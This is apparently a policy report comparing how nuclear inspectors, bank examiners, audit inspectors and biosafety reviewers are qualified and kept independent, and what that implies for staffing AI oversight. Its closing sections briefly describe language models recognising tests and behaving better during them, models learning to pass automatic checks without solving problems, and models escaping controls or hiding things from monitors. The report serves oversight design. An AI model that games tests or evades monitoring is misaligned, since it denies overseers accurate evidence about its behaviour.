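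The limit was seven years until recently. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the Commission voted in September 2025 to raise it because the posts were still hard to fill. The Commission also asked for a later assessment of how this and other changes had affected recruitment and retention. That assessment could show whether the NRC has more residents, but not whether those in their ninth year at a plant are more lenient than those in their second. In 1997 the NRC said it aimed to balance objectivity and experience in the resident programme. Neither limit seems to be based on a measurement of where that balance lies.

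The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a plant, so an inspector who is unfairly harsh also fails the standard. Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which gives them another plant to compare with their own. Managers observe each inspector on site at least once a year, where practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review.

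Managers also ask people at the plants for feedback on inspectors. This can reveal unprofessional behaviour, but it could make inspectors wary of upsetting those people, so managers are supposed to check whether complaints are valid before acting on them.

If a plant asks an NRC inspector to recommend a contractor, the inspector must normally refer it to general sources such as an industry directory or a professional society. Separate ethics rules bar inspectors from owning shares in nuclear companies on a list the agency maintains.

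These rules are relevant to Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators because those evaluators, like resident inspectors, would gain detailed knowledge of one organisation while working beside its staff. A 10-year limit would probably be far too long to matter in frontier AI, but it could be useful for evaluators to spend time at another developer each year if confidentiality rules allowed it.

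### International and British approaches

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries set up nuclear regulators, sorts competence into almost the same four areas as the NRC: legal and organisational knowledge, technical disciplines, regulatory practices, and personal and behavioural skills. The IAEA applies them to whole organisations as well as to individuals, using its Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN) method.

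A regulator using SARCoN first works out which competences its tasks require and at what level. Staff and managers then rate the staff's current levels, and the gap is the difference between the required and current levels. If a job needs level 3 in reactor physics and the person doing it is at level 1, the gap is 2. The regulator then decides which gaps matter most and whether to fill them by training, hiring or using outside experts.

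This could help the state agencies that have just acquired AI duties by showing them what they lack before they start judging auditors. Its main weakness is that it relies on people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues. Staff who have never tested an AI model may not know what good testing involves, so they may underestimate both the level of expertise they need and how far they are from it.

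Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) appoints its inspectors under the Energy Act 2013. The Act requires only that they appear to the ONR to be suitably qualified, which is about as vague as the AI laws, but the ONR employs many nuclear specialists who can judge whether an applicant is good enough. Each inspector's written appointment lists the legal powers that person may use, so the ONR can match powers to competence. British inspectors generally visit plants from the ONR's offices, so they have less daily contact with plant staff than American resident inspectors do, and fewer chances to notice small changes.

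### Whether the training works

GAO reported in 2013 that inspectors in the West recorded more than two and a half times as many violations per reactor as those in the Southeast, although Chapter 1245 set the same national training requirements for both. This difference raises doubts about how far shared training leads inspectors to judge consistently.

A third possible explanation, besides differences in the plants or in detection rates, is that inspectors in both regions noticed similar problems but classified them differently. NRC inspection reports generally leave out "minor" findings, which inspectors pass to the plant to fix and are not supposed to track. Suppose two inspectors each notice the same 20 faults, but one considers 15 of them more than minor and the other only 6. The first inspector would report two and a half times as many findings with the same detection rate.

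This third explanation best fits the smaller regional gap in serious violations and the NRC's later analysis, but it does not rule out real differences between plants. The training may also have helped preserve regional habits, because local supervisors sign off on most of it and recruits learn on the job from colleagues in their region.

The NRC has since changed how inspectors decide whether a finding is more than minor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates*, the agency expects fewer findings of very low safety significance and more consistent reporting. Regional counts could then converge because inspectors report less, even if they are no better at finding faults.

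No published study appears to have tested whether people who do well in the programme become better inspectors. At least once a year, the NRC reviews board results, feedback forms and comments from regional representatives. These reviews can show where candidates struggle or which courses staff dislike, but not how many defects inspectors miss. A 2016 review of inspector training led the NRC to encourage practice boards, more credit for earlier experience and sign-offs by people with recent knowledge of the subject. These changes are sensible, but they do not measure how well inspectors perform once qualified.

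Such a study would be difficult with the older route. People who fail do not inspect independently, so the NRC cannot compare their work with that of people who pass. Boards also leave out candidates' names when they report weaknesses to the headquarters staff who monitor the training, so staff cannot match those reports to later performance.

A study should be easier for the resident route because each assessment is stored in the trainee's electronic record. The NRC could check whether trainees who often received "not ready yet" became weaker inspectors. It would still need a better measure of performance than the number of violations an inspector records. For example, a second inspector could independently check the same equipment, or inspectors could take a blind test like those for ultrasonic inspectors, who look for hidden cracks in metal.

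## How financial supervisors train and commission examiners

American bank regulators train examiners for about three years before letting them lead an examination, a year longer than the NRC gives reactor inspectors to qualify. Examiners who complete the training earn a commission, which certifies that they can lead examinations.

An examiner checks whether a bank is financially sound, well run and obeying the law. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for many banks with less than $3 billion in assets, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, the quality of its assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its sensitivity to market changes. They also give an overall rating, which is not an average of the six, so they must judge how much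 each problem matters. An overall rating of 3 or worse typically leads to enforcement action.

Three federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other insured state-chartered banks. The FDIC supervised about 2,900 banks in March 2024, more than the other two combined.

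### Earning a commission

The FDIC first screens applicants on their experience and references, and on their transcripts if they qualify through education. The best applicants then take a timed writing test. The FDIC's *Financial Institution Specialist Applicant Preparation Guide* lists the scoring criteria as clear and well-supported ideas, structure, tone and grammar. Those who pass may get an interview, in which a panel of experienced employees asks standard questions about skills such as analysis and adaptability. Neither the writing test nor the interview seems designed to test knowledge of banking, which the FDIC teaches later. AI testing institutes, by contrast, hire people who can already evaluate models and leave them to learn oversight on the job.

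Recruits then alternate between classroom courses and supervised work on real examinations. The FDIC's *Examiner Training Programs* lists core courses on financial analysis, loans, managing a bank's assets and liabilities, and running an examination. In the financial analysis course, trainees use bank data to assess risk and work out how the six ratings affect one another, then present their conclusions in writing and aloud, according to the FDIC's *Program Overview*.

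Trainees generally have 30 to 42 months of experience when they take the course on running an examination. By then, they should have prepared every section of an examination report and led at least one practice examination. Banking Dive reports that they must also pass a technical exam to earn the commission.

This route is too slow for a new AI oversight body that needs staff quickly. The first recruits of a body that opened in December 2026 and copied it would not qualify until about the end of 2029, nearly two years after the Illinois audit requirement begins. Examiners who leave also take a long time to replace. The FDIC inspector general's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) cites the training period as a reason to plan staffing well ahead, after a year in which the FDIC lost 20% of its staff.

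| Agency | Training before the commission | Final test | Training in information technology (IT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC | Core courses and supervised examinations | Technical exam | A course in the main programme, then continuing training |
| OCC | Courses, on-the-job assignments and a personal training plan | Uniform Commission Exam | A specialty that some examiners enter |
| Federal Reserve | One of three tracks: large institutions, community banks or consumer compliance | Proficiency test | Optional specialist training after the commission |

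The OCC's route is similar. Its *Continuous Learning and Career Development* says the Comptroller judges examiners' qualifications by whether they pass the Uniform Commission Exam. An older OCC careers page, *Bank Examiner Careers*, describes the exam as testing whether someone has the knowledge and skills to lead an examination.

At the Federal Reserve, trainees specialise earlier, by type of institution. Schmeling (2019), in *The Federal Reserve’s Approach to Examination Staff Training*, explains that they work at a variety of banks to see how different practices succeed in different circumstances. The regional Reserve Banks track trainees' performance and request their commissions, but staff at the Board in Washington decide whether to grant them. The Board's staff also decide whether experienced hires can skip parts of the programme, according to the Federal Reserve (2017). This central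 check could catch a region with low standards, although the Board's staff depend partly on what the region tells them. At the NRC, by contrast, regional managers sign off on most of an inspector's qualification.

It can be hard to keep a realistic final test secret while giving candidates enough feedback. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which examines firms for compliance with consumer law, uses a case study as part of commissioning. Its inspector general, the Federal Reserve OIG (2024), found that examiners did not consistently get adequate feedback, partly because the bureau limited it to keep the case secret. An AI oversight body that reused test cases would face the same trade-off, since detailed feedback helps candidates improve but also reveals the answers.

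### Adding specialists to a team of generalists

A commissioned examiner knows something about every part of a bank, but some problems require deeper knowledge. GAO reported that information technology was among the most common subjects of concerns the OCC raised with banks between January 2018 and May 2023. OCC examiners have been able to specialise in areas such as bank information technology and capital markets, including derivatives, according to the OCC's *Entry-Level Examiners*.

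Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how much it would lose on its derivatives if interest rates rose sharply. A generalist can check whether someone other than the model's builders tested it and whether managers acted on the results. A specialist can redo part of the calculation and may find that the model understates the loss. The generalist may then be better placed to judge whether the bank has enough capital to absorb the larger loss.

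Until 2017, the Federal Reserve let trainees choose information technology as their specialty before they were commissioned. Examiners now earn a general commission first and can then take specialist training in the subject. These specialists know how a bank works and what a finding needs to contain. But a security expert from industry may not want to spend three years learning to assess loans first, and an AI oversight body that required something similar of model evaluators would probably lose many good candidates.

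State regulators offer experienced outsiders a shorter route. *Certified Cyber Security Examiner (CCSE)*, from the CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, describes a certificate that normally requires five years of examination experience, though the association can accept equivalent industry experience instead. Candidates must also have taken part in at least ten examinations of information technology or cybersecurity and, in the previous three years, completed 96 hours of advanced courses. At least half of the courses must cover technical security risks. The ten examinations matter most for outsiders, because they show that a candidate has applied technical knowledge to oversight.

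Agencies can also use outside experts. The Federal Reserve has guidelines for using them, but only employees with a credential from the Board may examine a bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Examiner Credentials, Commissions, and Conflicts of Interest*. A trained examiner therefore remains responsible for the examination and has to understand the expert's advice well enough to act on it.

A specialist's finding is of little use if the person in charge removes it. FDIC examiners from two banks told GAO they were concerned that managers changed their conclusions without consulting them or were unreceptive to other views. Unlike the other two agencies, the FDIC had no formal process to ensure that managers consulted large-bank examination teams before changing a conclusion. The OCC's procedures include documenting disagreements between examiners and their supervisors. A similar record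 would be valuable in an AI audit led by an accounting firm, where the lead auditor may not understand why a model evaluator is worried.

Specialists also need current methods. The FDIC introduced its programme for examining banks' information technology in 2016. By 2023 its inspector general had found that the programme no longer reflected federal guidance and that the FDIC had not told examiners about updates to the programme, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OIG Report* (2023).

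### Loans, rotation and cooling-off periods

Federal criminal law forbids examiners from borrowing from banks they examine, with exceptions for credit cards and home mortgages on ordinary terms. The OCC requires new hires to sell their bank securities. The Federal Reserve also bars examiners from working on any bank if their relationship with it could create even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

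The agencies rotate staff to keep them from growing too close to one bank's managers. At the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the people who manage the supervision of a large bank rotate every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The FDIC lets nobody lead more than two examinations in a row at the same small bank. It also rotates those who lead examinations of large banks, but in 2024 it had no such rule for case managers, who play a key role in supervising those banks.

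GAO recommended a rotation rule for case managers, and the FDIC disagreed. GAO argued that rotation reduces the influence of any one employee. This is plausible, but it does not show that five years is the right limit, and the NRC allows twice as long at a reactor.

A senior examiner who supervised a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. Those who break this rule face a fine of up to $250,000, an industry ban of up to five years, or both.

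The Federal Reserve's restriction on examiners joining banks they supervised covers few people. *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners and Work Paper Reviews* (2021) applies it to senior examiners, defined as those who have continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a single bank and spend more than 70% of their time on it for at least two consecutive months. Someone who led a bank's supervision but spent 60% of their time on it could join that bank immediately, as could a cybersecurity specialist who examined it full time without a leadership role. A similar rule in AI oversight would probably miss many of the people developers most want to hire.

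The Federal Reserve has a second safeguard that does cover specialists. If any examiner joins a bank they examined in the previous 12 months, independent staff must review their work on it, normally within 60 days. The reviewers check whether the examiner followed procedures and whether the examiner weakened a finding to improve their chances of getting the job. They can spot a finding that the examiner deleted without explanation, but probably not a problem that the examiner noticed and never wrote down.

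The FDIC has a similar policy for people who led examinations, covering the previous 18 months. The agency also has to know where its former staff have gone, and in 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for collecting information about departing employees' next jobs. California could add such a review to AB 1405 without restoring the 12-month wait that legislators removed.

### Inspecting the auditors

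Companies pay private accounting firms to audit their accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those firms. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Individual accountants hold state licences, and firms must register with the PCAOB before auditing companies listed in the United States.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. An audit can therefore be deficient even if the company's accounts are correct. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report before the board approves it. They can then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the report.

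Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. This allowed Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, to compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and their clients reported serious weaknesses in financial controls more often. These clients also showed fewer signs of having manipulated their earnings.

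Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, so it is less likely that the first group was already better. The pattern also held in places with and without a local audit regulator. But countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ from those that refuse them in other ways that affect audits over time.

One of Lamoreaux's three measures, whether auditors warn that a client may not survive, is also doubtful. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, compared common measures with deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors had found in individual audits. Several predicted deficiencies as expected, but audits were more likely to be deficient when the auditor had issued such a warning. Auditors may sometimes issue one to protect themselves when they have not done enough work. Lamoreaux's other two results do not depend on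 this measure.

*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) found that a first inspection improved audits beyond the effect of the threat of inspection. It studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Since audits improved for these clients too, the auditors had probably changed their general methods, not just their work on the files that inspectors were likely to see.

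When the PCAOB first gained access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, it found deficiencies at an unacceptable rate, in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, according to Compliance Week's *All Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act articles*. This fits Lamoreaux's results, but eight audits are too few to conclude much about a whole country's auditors.

Recent inspections of the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, are harder to interpret. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they checked in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), if nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall as large as the overall one from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times.

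According to the article, it is more likely that the inspectors' findings became weaker than that the audits became better. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The 2025 reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The article acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential. The firms may have improved, or the PCAOB may have selected easier audits. As with the NRC's regional violation counts, an outsider cannot tell from the published rates which explanation is right.

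The FRONTIER Act would create a similar arrangement for AI, with the government checking the work of private IVOs. One advantage is that a public body needs fewer scarce experts to review assessments than to carry them all out. Government checks also give an IVO a reason to be strict with a developer that pays it. Illinois has private auditors, but no public body routinely inspects their work.

The comparison with accounting has limits. PCAOB inspectors can apply detailed standards for how much evidence is enough, but AI auditors don't have such standards yet. There are also far fewer frontier developers than listed companies, so an AI auditor might complete only five audits in a year, whereas the PCAOB checked 64 at each of the four largest accounting firms in 2025. If 45% of an AI auditor's work were deficient, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing five sound audits in a row.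 A public body could review every AI audit in depth, but it would need years of deficiency rates to learn which auditors were good.

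## How biosafety reviewers and laboratory inspectors are chosen

In the United States, committees inside universities and other research institutions review experiments before they start, and federal inspectors visit the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. These reviewers and inspectors are mostly chosen because they already know the science, and are left to learn the rules, whereas the FDIC hires people who can write and reason and then teaches them banking.

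### Committees that review experiments

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires the institutions it supports to have an institutional biosafety committee if they work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA (genetic material combined or built in the laboratory). According to an NIH self-assessment tool (2014), the NIH Guidelines require each committee to have at least five members who collectively have expertise in this technology and can assess the safety of the research and identify risks to public health or the environment. At least two members must represent the surrounding community and have no tie to the institution apart from the committee.

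The committee's members need the required expertise only as a group, so the two outsiders need not be scientists. A committee could consist of three virologists employed by the university and two local residents. The residents would be the most independent members, but they might have to rely on the virologists to judge whether an experiment was dangerous, and the virologists could outvote them.

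Riskier work also requires a biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and advises researchers. The committee rules at Virginia Tech, which restate NIH's, require an officer to attend reviews of experiments that use large cultures or take place at biosafety level 3. Level 3 is the second highest of four containment levels and is used for pathogens that can spread through the air or cause potentially fatal infections.

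Biosafety staff can earn voluntary credentials. A consultant quoted in the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative* holds two of these, Registered Biosafety Professional and Certified Biological Safety Professional. Registration requires a review of the applicant's education and experience, and certification also requires an exam. NRC inspectors, by contrast, must qualify before they can work alone. A policy that NIH proposed in August 2026 lists a biosafety officer's duties but no required credentials. An exam can test whether someone knows the subject, but not whether they would report a serious problem to the institution that pays them.

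### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Since June 2025, institutions have had to publish the approved minutes of their biosafety committee meetings, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH Transparency Guidance* (2025). Under the same changes, NIH posts lists of committee members, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Outsiders can now see who reviewed an experiment and look for committees that treat similar work differently.

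NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, goes further, with a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines six months after NIH publishes a final version. A timetable from NIH (2026) put publication in fall 2026, and the comment period closed on October 19. A comparison by NIH (2026) lists the main changes.

| Subject | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Most genetically modified organisms, natural human pathogens, toxins and prions (infectious proteins) |
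| Approval by one member | Not allowed | Allowed for listed types of lower-risk work |
| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | Committees can approve it for Risk Group 2, the second lowest of four classes of pathogen |
| What the institution sends NIH | Committee registration and yearly updates | A written assurance that NIH approves for up to four years |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom of information requests | Posted on the institution's website |

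The draft keeps the minimum of five members and the two outsiders, but calls for expertise in biohazards generally. It would require a biosafety officer for work at levels 3 and 4 and for research on gene drives, which make offspring more likely to inherit a chosen genetic element. It would no longer require one for large cultures.

Requiring expertise of the committee as a whole offers less protection if one member can approve an experiment alone, because that member may lack knowledge the others have. The member can refer difficult cases to the others, but will see no reason to if they miss the risk. The draft makes institutions responsible for "appropriate" training but doesn't specify a course or exam.

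The draft also bars members from reviewing projects in which they take part or have a conflict of interest, although they still count towards the quorum. Unless NIH interprets "conflict" very broadly, members employed by the institution could still review a colleague's project that brings it a large grant.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous and seriously harm society. An institution proposing a project that might fall under the ban needs a review entity of at least five life science experts with "sufficient knowledge" and no conflicts of interest. "Sufficient knowledge" is about as vague as California's "sufficient technical expertise." A new federal review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy's section on roles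 does not specify qualifications for the body's members. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to set up the body.

Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal might fall under the ban, and each year this body will be able to audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative statements. This power is unusually useful because auditors can look for missed problems in reports that appear clean, although their estimate of the error rate will depend on how many errors they recognise. Suppose researchers file 1,000 negative statements and 20 are wrong. A random audit of 250 would include about 5 of the wrong ones. Auditors who recognised all 5 would correctly estimate the error rate at 2%, while auditors who recognised only half would put it at about 1%.

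### Inspectors of the most dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture. In December 2016 the programme covered 276 laboratories, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). Inspections range from one person working for a day to as many as 10 people working for a couple of weeks.

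The vast majority of inspectors had advanced degrees. Many at CDC had doctorates in microbiology or related fields, and many at APHIS had doctorates in veterinary medicine. But a doctorate in microbiology doesn't teach someone what the regulations require, and internal reviews in 2015 and 2016 found that inspectors' knowledge of the regulations was inconsistent and that their skills and methods varied. Several laboratories told GAO that inspectors had presented their own ideas of best practice as legal requirements.

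To make inspections more consistent, CDC recommended identifying which checklist items could be assessed with numbers and giving inspectors more specific guidance and training on the rest. This should reduce disagreement between inspectors, but it could also lead them to focus on whatever is easiest to count.

Experts and laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent too much time counting vials. A thief could take a little from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Some laboratories also complained that inspectors checked whether nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert." APHIS officials acknowledged that it was much easier to check for a lock on a door than to tell whether scientists were carrying out a procedure safely.

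The recent high-profile incidents were safety failures, not thefts. In 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years. The programme left laboratories to verify their own procedures, and some experts thought its lack of attention to those procedures might have contributed to such incidents. The inspectors may have known enough science to examine the procedures, but the programme assigned them other work. Inspectors in Britain and Canada, by contrast, do not count vials at every visit.

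Inspectors' knowledge also goes out of date. CDC inspectors told GAO they needed more training in new laboratory techniques and equipment. Inspectors at both agencies could rarely attend conferences because they travelled so much and had to compete for training money with agency scientists who had research to present. HHS OIG, the inspector general of CDC's parent department, also recommended more training for CDC's inspectors.

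Staff shortages made this worse. In August 2017, 7 of CDC's 51 inspector posts were vacant. APHIS had only 11 posts and had given a security specialist the extra job of inspecting ventilation systems, which help keep pathogens from escaping. Each agency planned its own staffing, and neither had worked out what the whole programme needed. In response to GAO's recommendations, the agencies assessed their needs together and by September 2020 had created a 12-course curriculum for new inspectors and a 6-course curriculum for experienced ones. GAO now lists all 11 of its recommendations as implemented, but that doesn't show whether inspectors who take the courses find more hazards.

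GAO's other main concern was independence, because CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that the programme regulates. The agencies had agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they also agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all Agriculture Department laboratories. APHIS still led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

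Even when APHIS led an inspection of a CDC laboratory, CDC inspectors took part because they knew more about human pathogens. APHIS's lack of expertise therefore made the inspection less independent. An AI oversight body would have a similar problem if it had to borrow a developer's engineers to understand that developer's models.

It is harder to tell whether the programme was lenient towards government laboratories. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. It also referred various laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer laboratories in CDC's own parent department after two such incidents in 2014. Both facts look like favouritism, but the 10 suspensions and revocations are hard to interpret unless we know how many serious violations federal laboratories committed.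 The agencies have since written joint procedures for deciding who leads inspections, and in 2019 an external review made eight more recommendations on independence.

### The foot-and-mouth escape at Pirbright

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious livestock disease, broke out in Surrey, England, after the virus escaped from the Pirbright research site. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected the site. It also paid for about 65% of the work of the Institute for Animal Health, one of three organisations there. If Defra's inspectors had demanded expensive repairs, they could have raised the cost of research their own department needed.

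The government asked Sir Bill Callaghan to review the rules on animal pathogens. His review concluded that Defra was not in a position to act as an independent regulator, according to the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee. In Defra's (2008) summary of the findings, the department should stop being regulator, licensor and inspector while it was also a major customer.

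The review recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated laboratories working with human pathogens, become the single regulator for human and animal pathogens. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* records that the government accepted this. HSE took over inspection and enforcement in April 2008, but Defra kept issuing the licences, according to the UK Government, so the separation was incomplete at first.

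The conflict of interest at Pirbright may not have caused the escape, although the case is a natural example for people who put independence first. Iain Anderson, who led another review of the outbreak, blamed weaknesses in the whole regulatory system and described Defra's regulator as doing his best with limited resources. An independent inspector with equally limited resources might have missed the same problems.

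The transfer also meant losing some expertise. HSE had led the Pirbright investigation because it had experience investigating accidents, but it had not regulated the site's biosecurity. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee warned that HSE would need veterinary expertise and more resources. According to GAO, by 2017 HSE expected its inspectors to be experts in biosafety and British regulations, and they could take unfamiliar scientific questions to outside advisory committees. These committees let HSE get specialist advice while staying independent of the laboratories.

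Callaghan (2007) predicted that good regulation could reduce the risk of another such escape to almost zero. Years without an escape would be only weak evidence for this, partly because the ageing site was also due to get new high-containment laboratories, which could have reduced the risk regardless of who inspected them.

### What incident records reveal

There is very little evidence on which biosafety overseers do the best work. CDC's *Select Agents and Toxins* reported in 2020 that since 2003 there had been no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory, no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness in surrounding communities from this work. This record is reassuring about the laboratories, but it cannot show which inspectors are better.

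Smaller incidents are more common, but the programme depends on laboratories to report them. Nearly 75% of laboratories registered with CDC reported no theft, loss or release from 2013 through 2015, according to HHS OIG. Some may have been very careful, but CDC officials worried that others were underreporting.

Laboratories' opinions of inspectors have a similar weakness. Most laboratory representatives told GAO that inspectors generally had the right expertise. Laboratories are likely to notice an unreasonable demand, but they may not know about a hazard the inspector missed, and they have little reason to complain if they do. The committees' membership lists and minutes show who made a decision and what it was, but not whether it was right.

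NIH's draft policy would create a national centre to collect and analyse data on incidents and near-misses. Institutions could report near-misses confidentially, and NIH would not use these reports for enforcement unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. This should encourage honest reporting and give researchers many more events to study. But the centre would have to remove details that identify people and institutions, so researchers could not trace a near-miss back to the committee that approved the experiment. Institutions would also have to post incident reports online, and researchers could trace those to committees, but the institutions that report most honestly might then appear to have the worst committees.

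## The case for putting technical knowledge first

People who put technical knowledge first argue that an overseer who doesn't understand an AI system cannot ask the right questions about it or notice when an answer is misleading. They would recruit technical experts and teach them the rules afterwards, as biosafety programmes do with scientists.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming results on tests the company picked. They also demand strict independence, so they don't rank knowledge above everything. But letting auditors choose the tests makes sense only if they know enough to choose well.

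Overseers get most of their evidence from developers, who usually design the tests of their own models, run them and write the summary that an overseer reads. Suppose a company reports that a new model failed 95 of 100 tasks related to building a weapon. An overseer who knows nothing about evaluation can check that the number matches the company's records. Someone who has run such tests will also ask how long the model could work on each task, which software tools it had and whether anyone tried rewording the instructions, since any of these can turn a failure into a success. Without that knowledge, even an honest overseer with 20 years of experience could accept a result that means very little.

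Supporters can also argue that the other qualities are easier to add later. A law can forbid auditors from owning shares in a developer, and a manual can explain how to write up a finding. The argument is only partly convincing, because the NRC and the FDIC teach technical knowledge too. But that takes them two to three years, and their subjects change much more slowly than AI.

### Seven tasks in AI oversight

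| Task | Knowledge it needs | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a test measured what it claims | How to get a model's best performance, and how models behave when they notice a test | The lead |
| Interpreting numbers | Sampling, uncertainty and survey design | The lead for the basics, a statistician for hard cases |
| Tracing behaviour to its causes | How developers train models and what they reward | A specialist with recent experience |
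| Checking security | How attackers steal models, and how models could escape controls | A specialist |
| Assessing biological or chemical risk | Laboratory practice and what a novice would find hard | A specialist |
| Reviewing a safety argument | How the claims depend on one another and which matter most | The lead |
| Interviewing staff | Enough of the subject to ask a good follow-up question | The lead, with a specialist present |

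Deciding what a test proves is a bigger job than running it. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out that a test shows how a system behaved under particular conditions, and an auditor has to judge whether that is enough to support the claim being made about the system. For example, an image classifier that copes with random noise may still fail in fog. The researchers drew up 43 requirements for such audits from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits.

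Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and, for this reason, doubted whether one of the tests was sensitive enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. To judge how much this matters, a reviewer needs to understand how testers look for signs of recognition and how often they would miss them.

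Overseers need technical knowledge to interpret the numbers that developers report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no."

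A small survey can be weak evidence even if everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees are asked whether the model could do their job, and all say no. If 14% of all employees would say yes, the chance of getting this result is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The survey is therefore too small to confidently rule out that one employee in seven would say yes. A careful reader without technical training could have caught the missing answer, but it takes some knowledge of statistics to see that the survey would have been weak even without that mistake. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model.

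**Tracing behaviour to its causes.** When a model misbehaves, METR wants investigators to establish which "motives" drove it and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder. During training, developers reward a model for some outputs over others. If they reward it whenever its code passes an automatic check, it may learn to pass the check without solving the problem. An investigator needs to know enough to ask what the check was and how the model could have passed it without doing the work. Knowledge of how models are trained may be the hardest to find outside the companies, because developers keep their methods secret. Even the British institute's researchers don't learn how companies train the top models.

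To check security, overseers need to know whether an outsider could steal a model and whether the model could get around its controls. Anthropic's controls include monitoring the use of its models inside the company, running models in closed computing environments and reviewing proposed changes to its code. Many security specialists already know how to attack closed environments and code review, but fewer have tried to design a monitor for an AI system that might be hiding something.

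Subject experts who assess a model's biological or chemical risk should work with someone who knows how to evaluate models. A virologist can tell whether a model's instructions leave out a step that a novice could not supply. But a virologist who types in a few questions by hand may underestimate what a determined user could get from the same model over several weeks.

In its August report, Anthropic bases its safety argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) on eight claims. They include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

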